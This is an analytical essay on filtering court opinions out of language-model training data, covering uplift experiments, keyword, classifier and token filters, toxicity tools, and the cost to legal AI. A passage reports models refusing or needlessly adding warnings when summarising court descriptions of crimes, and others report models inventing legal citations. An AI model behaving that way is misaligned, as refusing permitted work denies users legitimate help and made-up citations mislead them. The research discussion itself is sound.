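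People have used court files to identify informants. In *Website Posting Information on Criminal Case Cooperation*, the chairs of two federal judiciary committees warned judges about a website that used public records, including court files, to name undercover officers and people suspected of helping the police (Tunheim and Cassell, 2006). *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes officials' testimony to a federal judge about informants who faced threats, violence and even death after their identities came out.

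The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation offices about harm to cooperating defendants and witnesses. *Survey of Harm to Cooperators* (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada, 2016) reports at least 571 instances of harm or threats in three years. Respondents often said that court documents or proceedings had been used to identify the person as a cooperator. The total depends on what respondents knew and remembered, and "proceedings" includes cases in which someone learned of the cooperation by listening in the courtroom. Still, this is much stronger evidence of harm from court records than any available evidence that they teach offenders criminal methods.

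A language model would probably add little to most of these crimes. A gang member looking for an informant usually knows which case to check, and the docket is more reliable than a model's memory. A model could also name the wrong person, who would then be in just as much danger. A search tool that reads dockets on request is a greater risk, and filtering the training data would not reduce that risk.

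In one case, court papers did contain a method. The DVD Copy Control Association, a film industry group, had sued to stop websites from distributing code that unlocked encrypted DVDs. McCullagh (2000) reported in *DVD Lawyers Make Secret Public*, a *Wired* article, that the association included the code in its court papers in January 2000 but forgot to ask the judge to seal them. The owner of one website said people had downloaded the document more than 21,000 times, according to an extract of the article that Webster (2000) posted.

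Despite the downloads, the court file may have given offenders almost no extra help. Website operators had been distributing the code since the previous October, according to Linux Today's *ComputerWorld* extract, so anyone who wanted it could probably have found it elsewhere.

No published case appears to involve an offender who learned how to commit a crime from a court record, with or without AI. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because prosecutors rarely need to show where a defendant learned the method. The Maryland contract killer's reading became known partly because his victims' families sued the manual's publisher.

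### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly tested whether training on court records helps offenders. A good test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on case law.

Researchers would train both models from scratch, with the same design and amount of text. One model's training data would include judgments and filings. The other's would have different text of equal length in their place, and researchers would also have to remove copies of the judgments from its web pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered and unfiltered models in a similar way for hazardous biology. Training several pairs from different random starting points would show how much two models differ by chance. A third version, trained on judgments with only the detailed passages masked, would test a narrower filter.

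The researchers would first test the models before any refusal training, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability to answer. Some questions would cover methods that appear in many judgments, and others would cover methods that appear in only one. Experts would check which answers a person could find by searching. The researchers would also give the filtered model the relevant judgments. If it then did as well as the unfiltered model, filtering would protect only against users who didn't supply the documents.

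A difference in knowledge between the filtered model and the model trained on case law would justify a trial with people. Novices might try to get false invoices past the controls of a mock company that uses pretend money. Professional auditors would check the invoices without knowing which help each novice had received. All participants could use web search and the court records. One group would have no model, another the filtered model, and a third the model trained on case law. The difference in results between the last two groups would be the uplift from training on court records.

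A trial like this can detect a large effect but not a small one. If 30% of people succeeded with the filtered model and 45% with the other, about 160 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a rise from 30% to 31% would take about 33,000 people in each group. For small effects, researchers would have to rely mostly on the knowledge tests. If the two models had the same knowledge, there would be little reason to expect their users to perform differently.

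Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably use small ones. But larger models memorise more of their training data, so they might learn methods from case law that a small model would miss. Researchers could test this by repeating the knowledge tests at several sizes and checking whether the gap between the two models widens with size.

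## How filtering works on legal text, and its errors

Premise 4 of the argument about methods is that filtering removes the help with acceptable drawbacks. Filtering can remove the help only if it leaves the model without the knowledge. Researchers have achieved this with dangerous biology, but nobody appears to have tried it with ordinary crime, which differs from biology in ways that make filtering harder. Filters for offensive language have also made serious mistakes on court opinions.

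### A filter step by step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail a filter meant to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used 24,453 scientific papers on related subjects, collected by the makers of a public benchmark. The full filter has three steps.

1. **Keyword list.** A language model picked specialised terms out of the papers. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their biology collection came from the dangerous subjects, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, as about 92% of web documents did.
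2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored the rest. It scored long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any one chunk passed a threshold.
3. **Removal.** The software deleted the flagged documents. The researchers then repeated a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same amount.

Suppose a developer built the same filter for vegetable-show fraud, with "pumpkin", "steward" and "entry form" on the keyword list. A judgment about a garden fence would pass without going to the classifier. A judgment about a pumpkin farm's unpaid stewards would go to the classifier, which should clear it. A judgment about pumpkin fraud at a show would also go to the classifier, which would remove it from the data.

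Looking up keywords takes almost no compute and eliminates most of the classifier's work. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to training compute.

A developer can also skip a step or change the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two keywords. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million. A version with the classifier and a high threshold removed 0.94%.

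### What the biology filter achieved

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested them on multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subjects, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the one with the strong filter got 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%, which is no better than guessing. The average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

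Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities.

Filtering is also harder to undo than most safeguards. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo a safeguard added to an open-weight model after pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the removed subject.

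That durability might not carry over to court records. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Larger models lost more ability, but further training on the removed proteins restored it for at most about $80.

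The harder part is getting the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their benchmark materials had cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. Court opinions, however, are free to download in bulk, and someone could find the hazardous ones with the same sort of classifier the developer used to remove them. For an open-weight model, filtering case law would therefore be a much lower barrier than filtering weapons research.

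Filtered models can also use information given to them in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The researchers add that a model probably helps little here, since a person who can search for the document could read it without a model.

The filter removed plenty of harmless text, including a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures in arguing that the critical problem with filtering is getting good labels at scale,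 and proposes instead confining dangerous knowledge to parameters that can be removed.

The 44% is weak evidence of how the list performed on the web as a whole, because the test documents were not typical of the web. More than a third were dangerous, a far larger share than on the web, and about a third of the harmless ones were web pages that the list had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on their actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer from the models' poor scores that the filter caught enough, and concede that it probably raised many false alarms.

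### How much of a judgment to remove

The *Deep Ignorance* filter deletes whole documents. This works reasonably well for a scientific abstract, which is short and about one thing. But a judgment may have fifty pages of law and one paragraph that explains how to get forged invoices past an accounts department, and deleting the document to remove that paragraph also removes the law.

| Unit of filtering | What happens to that judgment |
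|---|---|
| Source | It goes, along with every tax and divorce case in the collection. |
| Document | All fifty pages go if the filter catches the paragraph, and all fifty stay if it doesn't. |
| Passage | Only the paragraph goes, but other pages may describe the method again. |
| Token | Only particular words or phrases go, so the software has to assess every word. |

Length alone makes document filtering less accurate. Suppose a classifier scores a judgment one page at a time and wrongly flags one harmless page in 500. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 10% of harmless fifty-page judgments, because it has fifty chances to make a mistake on each. The keyword rule has the same problem, since two listed terms are much more likely to appear in fifty pages than in one.

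Scoring the whole document at once creates the opposite problem, because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences in US Supreme Court opinions that a filter rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The toxicity scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of the drop was correct, because the context showed that a judge was only quoting an insult, but the scores also fell for passages that were toxic by any definition. A filter could miss one paragraph on forging invoices among fifty pages on the law of evidence for the same reason.

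### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering at the smallest unit, the individual token. A classifier marks unwanted tokens, and the training software skips updating the model on them. In one version, the marked tokens remain as context for the rest of the sentence. In a stricter version, the software also replaces them with a placeholder.

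The researchers' models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about a thirtieth of the computing used for their largest model to predict medical text as badly as that model did after document filtering. For the stricter kind of token filtering, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth.

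These ratios measure how well a model predicts medical text, not how useful it would be to a patient or an attacker. The other tests gave similar results, though. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. Among models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of ability in medicine.

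Token filtering also made the models easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The stricter token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions nearly as often as health questions.

In a judgment, a token filter could blank out the description of the forged invoices and keep the ruling on whether the search of the office was lawful. Lawyers wouldn't need to label every word by hand, because classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. A program like the one that extracts offence descriptions from Slovak verdicts could supply a first set of labels.

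But labels for judgments would be harder to get right. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and even a phrase made mostly of everyday words, such as "insert the catheter", contains a strong clue. The crucial sentence in a fraud judgment may be "he waited until the manager went on holiday", which has no such clue. Rathi and Radford's classifier also separated one subject from another, whereas a fraud judgment is about fraud throughout, so the filter would have to separate an account of what happened from an explanation that someone could use to commit fraud.

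When Rathi and Radford deliberately switched some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting a low threshold, which removes far more text, and a large enough model can relearn much of the lost harmless material from what is left. But performance on every subject fell further as the filter removed more text. Rathi and Radford say this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which includes most descriptions of crime.

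### Is knowledge of crime like knowledge of biology?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but poorly against general tendencies, such as a willingness to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. They proposed this partly because other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving.

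Much of what the biology filter removed is precise knowledge, such as laboratory virology, that few people learn from novels. By contrast, a model can learn from news reports, crime fiction, accounting courses, banks' warnings and jokes that some employees steal by inventing suppliers. A filter for court records would leave all of these sources in the training data. Even a filter for the whole training set would be unlikely to find them all, because "supplier", "invoice" and "holiday" appear in millions of innocent documents and would fail the 40% rule that O'Brien and colleagues used to choose keywords.

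Experiments with simple facts show how much text a developer might have to remove. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after removing sentences that could teach it any of 500 chosen facts. One fact was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. Removing every sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton still left clues to where he died. Their strictest filter removed every sentence that mentioned Einstein. If models learn criminal methods the way they learn facts, cutting the one paragraph that explains a fraud may leave enough clues in the evidence, sentencing remarks and newspaper reports for a model to learn how it was done.

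A model can also learn a pattern without seeing a direct example of it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned the construction, because related ones remained. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that removing a passage doesn't always stop a model from completing it word for word, either. Judgments quote one another constantly, so removing one copy of a passage would often leave others, or close variants.

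Finally, *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model with enough background knowledge can work out something it never saw in training. For technical weapons, this takes a lot of chemistry or biology, but for the pumpkin fraud it takes only the knowledge that farms sell pumpkins and that village shows trust their entrants. A developer could remove every judgment about the fraud and the model would still quickly come up with the idea.

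None of these experiments involved crime, and most used small models, so they are only indirect evidence. Some criminal knowledge is technical and concentrated, such as how to make a particular drug or defeat a particular alarm, and a narrower filter aimed at it might work nearly as well as filtering does on virology. But the methods that judgments explain well are mostly simple deceptions, which filtering is least likely to keep a model from learning.

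### Toxicity filters and the Supreme Court

Many developers already run automatic filters over their training data, mostly to remove offensive or sexual text. These filters don't look for criminal methods, but the best public test of automatic filters on court opinions used them.

Some filters are word lists. C4, a widely used web collection, excluded every page containing any word from a list of obscenities. Applied to case law, that rule would delete a harassment judgment that quoted a listed word the supervisor had called the plaintiff. Henderson and colleagues note that judges commonly spell out such words when they are part of the evidence.

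Other filters use a classifier to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Henderson and colleagues ran four tools on sentences from Supreme Court opinions. Their examples include one sentence from each of three famous cases. In *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), the Court struck down a city's rule that made it harder to pass laws against housing discrimination, and the sentence includes the words "the majority needs no protection against discrimination". The sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) quotes a ban on interracial marriage that the Court struck down. The sentence from the notorious *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) declares that a free Black man descended from slaves was not a citizen.

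| Case | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

A score of 1 is a tool's highest confidence that a text is toxic. A developer who used Toxigen with a threshold of 0.8 to delete every opinion containing a toxic sentence would lose *Hunter* and *Loving* but keep *Dred Scott*. All four tools scored *Loving*, which ended the ban on interracial marriage, higher than the racist ruling in *Dred Scott*, so no threshold on any of them would remove *Dred Scott* and keep *Loving*.

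Old-fashioned language probably explains part of this, since these tools were trained mostly on modern text. Henderson and colleagues compared two of them across the Court's history and found that they agreed very little on the oldest opinions and somewhat more on recent ones. But the tools also define toxicity differently, and some count a quotation of a racist law as toxic while others don't. The share of sentences flagged as toxic in civil rights cases rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was often describing racist laws to strike them down.

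A filter for criminal methods would have a similar difficulty, because a judge who explains a fraud in order to convict someone uses many of the same words as a person teaching it.

### Do newer filters do better?

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied filtering on old books and newspapers that are free of copyright, not on court records. A filter designed for web pages tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". The researchers replaced it with Celadon, a filter that rates a text from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm. A text that mentions violence or a stereotype objectively should get a 0, so in principle *Loving* would pass. But Celadon was trained on the ratings of a language model that was very sensitive to any description of violence, and criminal judgments contain many such descriptions.

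Commercial tools have also improved at distinguishing accounts of harm from attempts to cause it. *SITO* (2026) tested one on messages related to scams, bullying and other harms. In English, the tool caught 88.6% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged none of the 126 accounts of past events or the 133 educational texts.

A tool that flags a scammer's message but not a description of the scam would let through judgments that describe scams, because a judgment is an account of past events. This helps a developer who wants to keep case law, but it is a problem for one who wants to remove criminal methods from the training data.

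The toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did worse. Out of 4,000 online comments, it correctly flagged 196 as toxic, missed 120 toxic ones, and flagged 118 harmless ones. The harmless comments it flagged were often political or emotional.

Word lists applied to criminal judgments also tend to flag passages that are distressing to read rather than passages that explain how to commit a crime. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 15,000 criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and searched them for long paragraphs containing at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. The search found 648. Of the 100 ranked most severe, 89 concerned sexual offences or children and 11 concerned physical violence. The list would miss a calm explanation of how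 someone forged invoices, because such a passage contains none of the listed words.

The Swiss study also found that some language models handle such passages badly. When asked to summarise the 100 passages, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 almost never refused, but added a warning to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 did neither. Developers increasingly use language models to label the training examples for filtering classifiers. A model that refuses to process a court's description of a crime, or adds a warning to it, may label the description as harmful even if it contains nothing useful to an offender.

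No one appears to have repeated the Supreme Court test with the newer filters. Doing so would take little effort, and any developer planning to filter case law could start with those three opinions.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

If hazardous opinions are rare, most of the opinions that even a good filter removes will be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection has 10 million opinions, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, explain a criminal method well enough to be hazardous. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

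The filter removes 9,500 hazardous opinions and misses 500. It also removes 2% of the 9,990,000 harmless opinions, or 199,800. So although the filter seems very accurate, it removes about 21 harmless opinions for every hazardous one. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Hazardous opinions removed | Hazardous opinions missed | Harmless opinions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
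| The example above | 9,500 | 500 | 199,800 |
| The error rates of the tool in *SITO* | 8,860 | 1,140 | 129,870 |
| A second classifier checks every flagged opinion | 9,025 | 975 | 19,980 |
| 1% of opinions are hazardous | 95,000 | 5,000 | 198,000 |

The third row assumes that the second classifier confirms 95% of the hazardous opinions and clears 90% of the harmless ones. Filtering is done in stages because the second check restores nearly 180,000 harmless opinions, though it also lets through 475 hazardous ones that the first filter had caught. It would work less well if both classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar labels.

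The second row is only a rough guide because the tool in *SITO* worked on messages, not judgments. Nobody knows the real share of hazardous opinions, which affects the ratio of harmless to hazardous opinions removed more than anything else in the table. If the share is 1%, the filter removes about two harmless opinions for each hazardous one, but at 0.01% it would remove about 210.

The missed opinions matter more when many opinions describe the same method. If only one describes it, the filter has a 95% chance of removing it. If 300 do, about 15 will probably get through, and a large model may learn the method from those. The filter is therefore most reliable for rarely described methods, which a model was unlikely to learn anyway.

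The harmless removals make up only 2% of the collection, and filtering smaller units, such as paragraphs, would reduce the loss further because a mistaken cut would leave the rest of the opinion in place. But false alarms are concentrated in text that closely resembles harmful material. In the *SITO* test, the tool wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by only a few words, and it flagged no messages on unrelated subjects. In case law, the harmless opinions most at risk would be other criminal appeals, lawsuits by fraud victims and disputes over whether a bank should have noticed the fraud. If the collection held 500,000 opinions about fraud and all the false alarms fell among them, the filter would delete about 40% of them.

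## What legal AI would lose

Losing 40% of the opinions about fraud would matter little if a model could learn the same law from other text. The training data would still include statutes, textbooks and legal news. Whether the loss from filtering is acceptable, as premise 4 requires, therefore depends on what a model can learn from opinions but not from these sources, and on whether it could look the opinions up instead.

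### What case law teaches

A statute states a general rule, and judges decide what it means for a particular person. *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (Chih and Hou, 2025) gives the example of a Taiwanese driver whose licence had expired before an accident. The law sets a heavier penalty for driving without a licence, but the court decided that failing to renew one was only an administrative matter. Someone who had read only the statute could easily have expected the heavier penalty to apply.

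In countries where precedent binds, lawyers also argue about whether an earlier decision applies. Suppose a court once upheld the disqualification of a gardener who bought a fully grown pumpkin and entered it in a village show. Another gardener buys a seedling and raises it at home, and the organisers disqualify her too. Her lawyer would try to distinguish the earlier case, which means showing that it differs in a way that matters. The lawyer could argue that the first gardener's pumpkin was grown by someone else. Court opinions contain many such arguments, usually with the judge's answer.

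Court records show how courts treat evidence, such as when a judge disbelieves a witness or decides that a gap in the accounts proves nothing. Statutes contain little about this, though how a court treats the evidence often decides a criminal case. Textbooks discuss the leading decisions but leave out most of the others.

### Experiments with legal training data

Developers of specialised legal models value case law. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, describes case documents as the most important kind of text for extra legal pretraining in any language, though this does not show how much they help.

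In 2022 Henderson and colleagues tested versions of BERT, an early type of language model that classifies text but doesn't write answers. The models had to choose the correct holding of a case, the point of law it decided. Ordinary BERT scored 71.3. A version trained on a sample of the whole Pile of Law, which includes contracts and statutes, scored 75.0, and one trained on case law alone scored 78.5. This suggests that opinions were better preparation for the test than a broad legal mixture. However, the test was drawn from opinions, and the researchers thought their model needed more training. The case-law model had scored only 75.4 in earlier work, before Henderson and colleagues tuned it, so tuning mattered nearly as much as the choice of text. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reported an improvement of about 7% from extra pretraining on legal text in much larger models.

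Two experiments from 2026 used newer models. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) further trained ModernBERT, already trained on two trillion tokens, on 8.3 million US court opinions. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of a Chinese model on about 100 billion more tokens, 60% of them legal, before teaching them to answer legal questions. Li, Chen and colleagues then compared these models with ones that had received only the question-answering training.

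| Model | Test | Without extra pretraining | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| ModernBERT | Choosing the correct holding | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| ModernBERT | Finding the passage a court cited | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| ModernBERT | Finding the passage relevant to a bar exam question | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| LegalOne, 1.7 billion parameters | Chinese legal qualification exam | 26.3 | 39.8 |
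| LegalOne, 4 billion | The same exam | 46.0 | 53.8 |
| LegalOne, 8 billion | The same exam | 52.6 | 56.4 |

The ModernBERT results are the closest available measure of what case law adds, and the gains are small. Giving the ordinary model 8,192 tokens of an opinion instead of 512 raised its score on the sorting test by 8.5 points, about four times the gain from the extra pretraining on case law. But ModernBERT's original training data is not public. If it already included many opinions, the experiment understates their value.

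LegalOne's gains are larger, but its legal text also included statutes, textbooks and academic papers, so the judgments may account for only part of the gains. The gain fell from 13.5 points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. If that trend continues, a leading commercial model would gain even less, though three model sizes are little evidence for a prediction.

A higher share of legal text does not always help. In the Korean experiments in *LegalMidm* (2026), extra pretraining on legal text alone produced worse results on most legal tasks than a mixture of legal and general text. In *LawInstruct* (2024), training a model to follow general instructions raised its accuracy on a set of legal tasks from 48.3% to 56%, and adding legal instructions raised it to 59.1%, but training on legal instructions alone reduced accuracy. Much of a model's legal ability seems to depend on general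 reading and reasoning.

Comparisons between legal and general models suggest the same thing. In *LAMUS* (2026), general models were better than legal ones at sorting sentences from US opinions by their role in the argument. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the facts of 3,462 Chinese cases and asked them to write the court's reasoning and orders. LegalOne, a legal model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.776 out of 1 on criminal cases, close to the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.801. It fell further behind on civil cases (0.657 against 0.730) and administrative ones (0.572 against 0.677).

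The comparison is between a small specialist model and much larger general models, all of which may have been trained on judgments, so it does not show that general models don't need case law. Their developers have probably trained them on a great deal of it, and Hu and colleagues could not rule out that some had been trained on the test cases themselves.

An experiment that removed court records from the training data would give a clearer answer, but the only one that comes close didn't test legal ability. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, then trained other versions that each left out one type of text. Leaving out the legal text, about 9% of the collection, lowered the average score on 27 sets of general questions by 0.6. Leaving out books lowered it by 2.7, and leaving out the main web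 crawl lowered it by 4.8. The 0.6 difference may be due to chance, since each version was trained only once and removing social media text appeared to raise the score by 0.4. The legal text probably included more than court opinions, which make up about 6% of the Pile.

No published experiment appears to have removed only case law from a model's pretraining and then tested the model on legal work. Researchers could measure the effect with the same pair of models they would need to measure uplift, by testing them on legal tasks as well as questions about crime.

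These studies mostly compare training on a lot of legal text with training on little or none. A filter that removed 2% of opinions would probably lower average performance too little for such tests to detect. But a small average drop can include a large drop in one area. A model trained without two-fifths of the fraud opinions might do worse on fraud and no worse on anything else.

### Can a model look up the cases instead?

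A model with retrieval can use a case without remembering it. Memory is a poor source of exact citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search tools. Given descriptions of legal problems from 1,000 recent US opinions, the models had to name the precedents the court had relied on. The best score was 6.8 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, which had extra legal training, scored 3.8. When the models did badly, they nearly always named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty. Telling them to admit uncertainty reduced the false answers but didn't produce more correct ones.

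The scoring was strict, because a suitable precedent counted as wrong if the court had not cited it. Models do better when they can choose which cases to cite. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

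GPT-4o achieved its low rate while choosing less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Other courts had cited its typical choice as few as 105 times, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5's. A model trained without court opinions might not learn about these less famous cases, since few other documents mention them. It would then depend more on retrieval than current models do.

Retrieval reduces how often models invent legal sources but doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models cited in exam answers. With sample answers to imitate, OpenAI's o3 invented 30.8% of those it cited, and adding the text of relevant law cut this to 22.8%. For Claude 3 Opus, the share fell from 17.6% to 5.1%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) cites tests by Varun Magesh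 and colleagues that found made-up material in 17% to 33% of responses from commercial legal research tools. All of these systems are now old, and current rates may be lower.

A search tool can also find the wrong documents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LegalGraphRAG*, asked a model to name the charge in Chinese criminal cases. It was right 42.8% of the time when given only correct reference material, but 29.8% of the time after they added six plausible but irrelevant documents. In their main test, a model with a basic search tool was more accurate than a same-size model without one in only five of eight comparisons.

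A model needs some legal skill to use the cases it retrieves. It has to choose useful searches, recognize when a promising case concerns a different rule, and distinguish the court's decision from a losing party's argument that the judge is merely describing. Training on case law is an obvious way to develop these skills, but general text may provide much of the same training. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* could use scientific abstracts given in a prompt, which is encouraging, although abstracts are much shorter and simpler than judgments. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that has never seen case law can work well with retrieved opinions.

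A developer could train the search tool on all the opinions and filter only the data for the model that writes answers. The ModernBERT results show that training on opinions slightly improves a model's ability to find relevant passages. The search tool only ranks documents, so it couldn't explain a criminal method to anyone. It would still pass the writing model opinions that describe criminal methods, but only when a user's question led to them.

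### Keeping the law and dropping the facts

The most attractive compromise would remove the account of the crime from each judgment and keep the legal reasoning. The layout of some judgments makes this look easy. Hu and colleagues automatically divided Chinese judgments into six parts, including one for the findings of fact and another for the court's reasoning. A developer could delete the findings and keep the rest.

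But judges repeat the facts when they reason about them. Chih and Hou tried to identify three kinds of reasoning in criminal judgments from Taiwan's higher courts:

- holdings, which interpret a legal concept in general terms
- evidentiary considerations, which explain why the court accepted or rejected evidence
- subsumption, which applies the law to the established facts

Each classifier was trained to recognise one kind of passage, using between 488 and 1,070 labelled sentences or paragraphs. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of about 70%, but its results section reports that the classifiers found over 90% of the relevant passages and that about 80% of the passages they picked out were correct, based on 100 test examples for each kind.

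Even with the better figures, a developer's filter would keep about 900 of every 1,000 passages of reasoning, plus about 225 passages of something else. Chih and Hou had no separate label for descriptions of the crime. They put them in an "irrelevant" category with everything else that wasn't the kind of reasoning they were looking for, so nobody knows how many of the 225 would describe a method.

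The main problem is that two of the three kinds of reasoning contain facts by nature, which better classifiers wouldn't change. When Chih and Hou ran their classifier on 2.25 million paragraphs, it labelled 47% as evidentiary considerations. In a fraud case, such a paragraph might explain how the invoices fooled the accounts department, because that is what the evidence proved. Keeping only the holdings would be safer, but they made up 13% of the sentences in a similar run. Doing so would also remove the application of rules to facts, which is much of what a model can't learn from statutes. For example, a reader can't make sense of the ruling on the expired licence without knowing that the licence had expired.

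Rewriting might work better than cutting. A language model could replace a detailed account of the forged invoices with a sentence stating that the defendant forged invoices and the company paid them. On the scale of procedural detail, this would turn an explanation into a narrative. Most legal arguments would remain intact, but an appeal that depends on exactly how the fraud worked would lose the detail that decided it. Li and colleagues already used a language model to paraphrase some of their training text and discarded versions that changed the meaning, although they weren't trying to remove anything.

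### Who would bear the cost

Criminal defendants have the most to lose, because most of the opinions that a filter wrongly removed would come from criminal cases. An opinion that describes a fraud in detail may also explain why the evidence didn't prove it, or why the police search was unlawful.

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, may also have less choice of model. Stammbach and Henderson note that information sent to a commercial model could lose its legal privilege, and a court could then order the defenders to disclose it. They could avoid this risk by running a small open model on their own computers. Small models gained the most from legal training in the LegalOne experiment, so they would probably lose the most from filtering.

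People without lawyers already struggle with unreliable tools. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. The latter usually can't search the commercial databases, and many don't know that a chatbot can make up a case. Automated checking helps only partly. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors the researchers had planted in legal briefs or found in model-written summaries, but its overall score implies that most of the citations it flagged were fine. It made some mistakes because free sources lacked the page numbers it needed.

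Small developers would find lost court opinions hard to replace. Bommarito and colleagues left even Wikipedia out of their collection because its licence requires attribution and sharing on the same terms. A developer with such strict rules can't use commercial textbooks instead, while a large company can pay for them.

The loss could be greater in places with little legal text. In *ALARB* (2025), a model further trained on Arabic court cases predicted verdicts as well as the best models tested. American opinions are no substitute for local ones. When Stammbach and Henderson trained ModernBERT on American opinions, it got better at filling in missing American legal terms but worse at filling in those of the European Court of Human Rights. A filter that removes 2% of American opinions leaves millions, but in a small country the same filter might remove the only published decision on some point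 of law.

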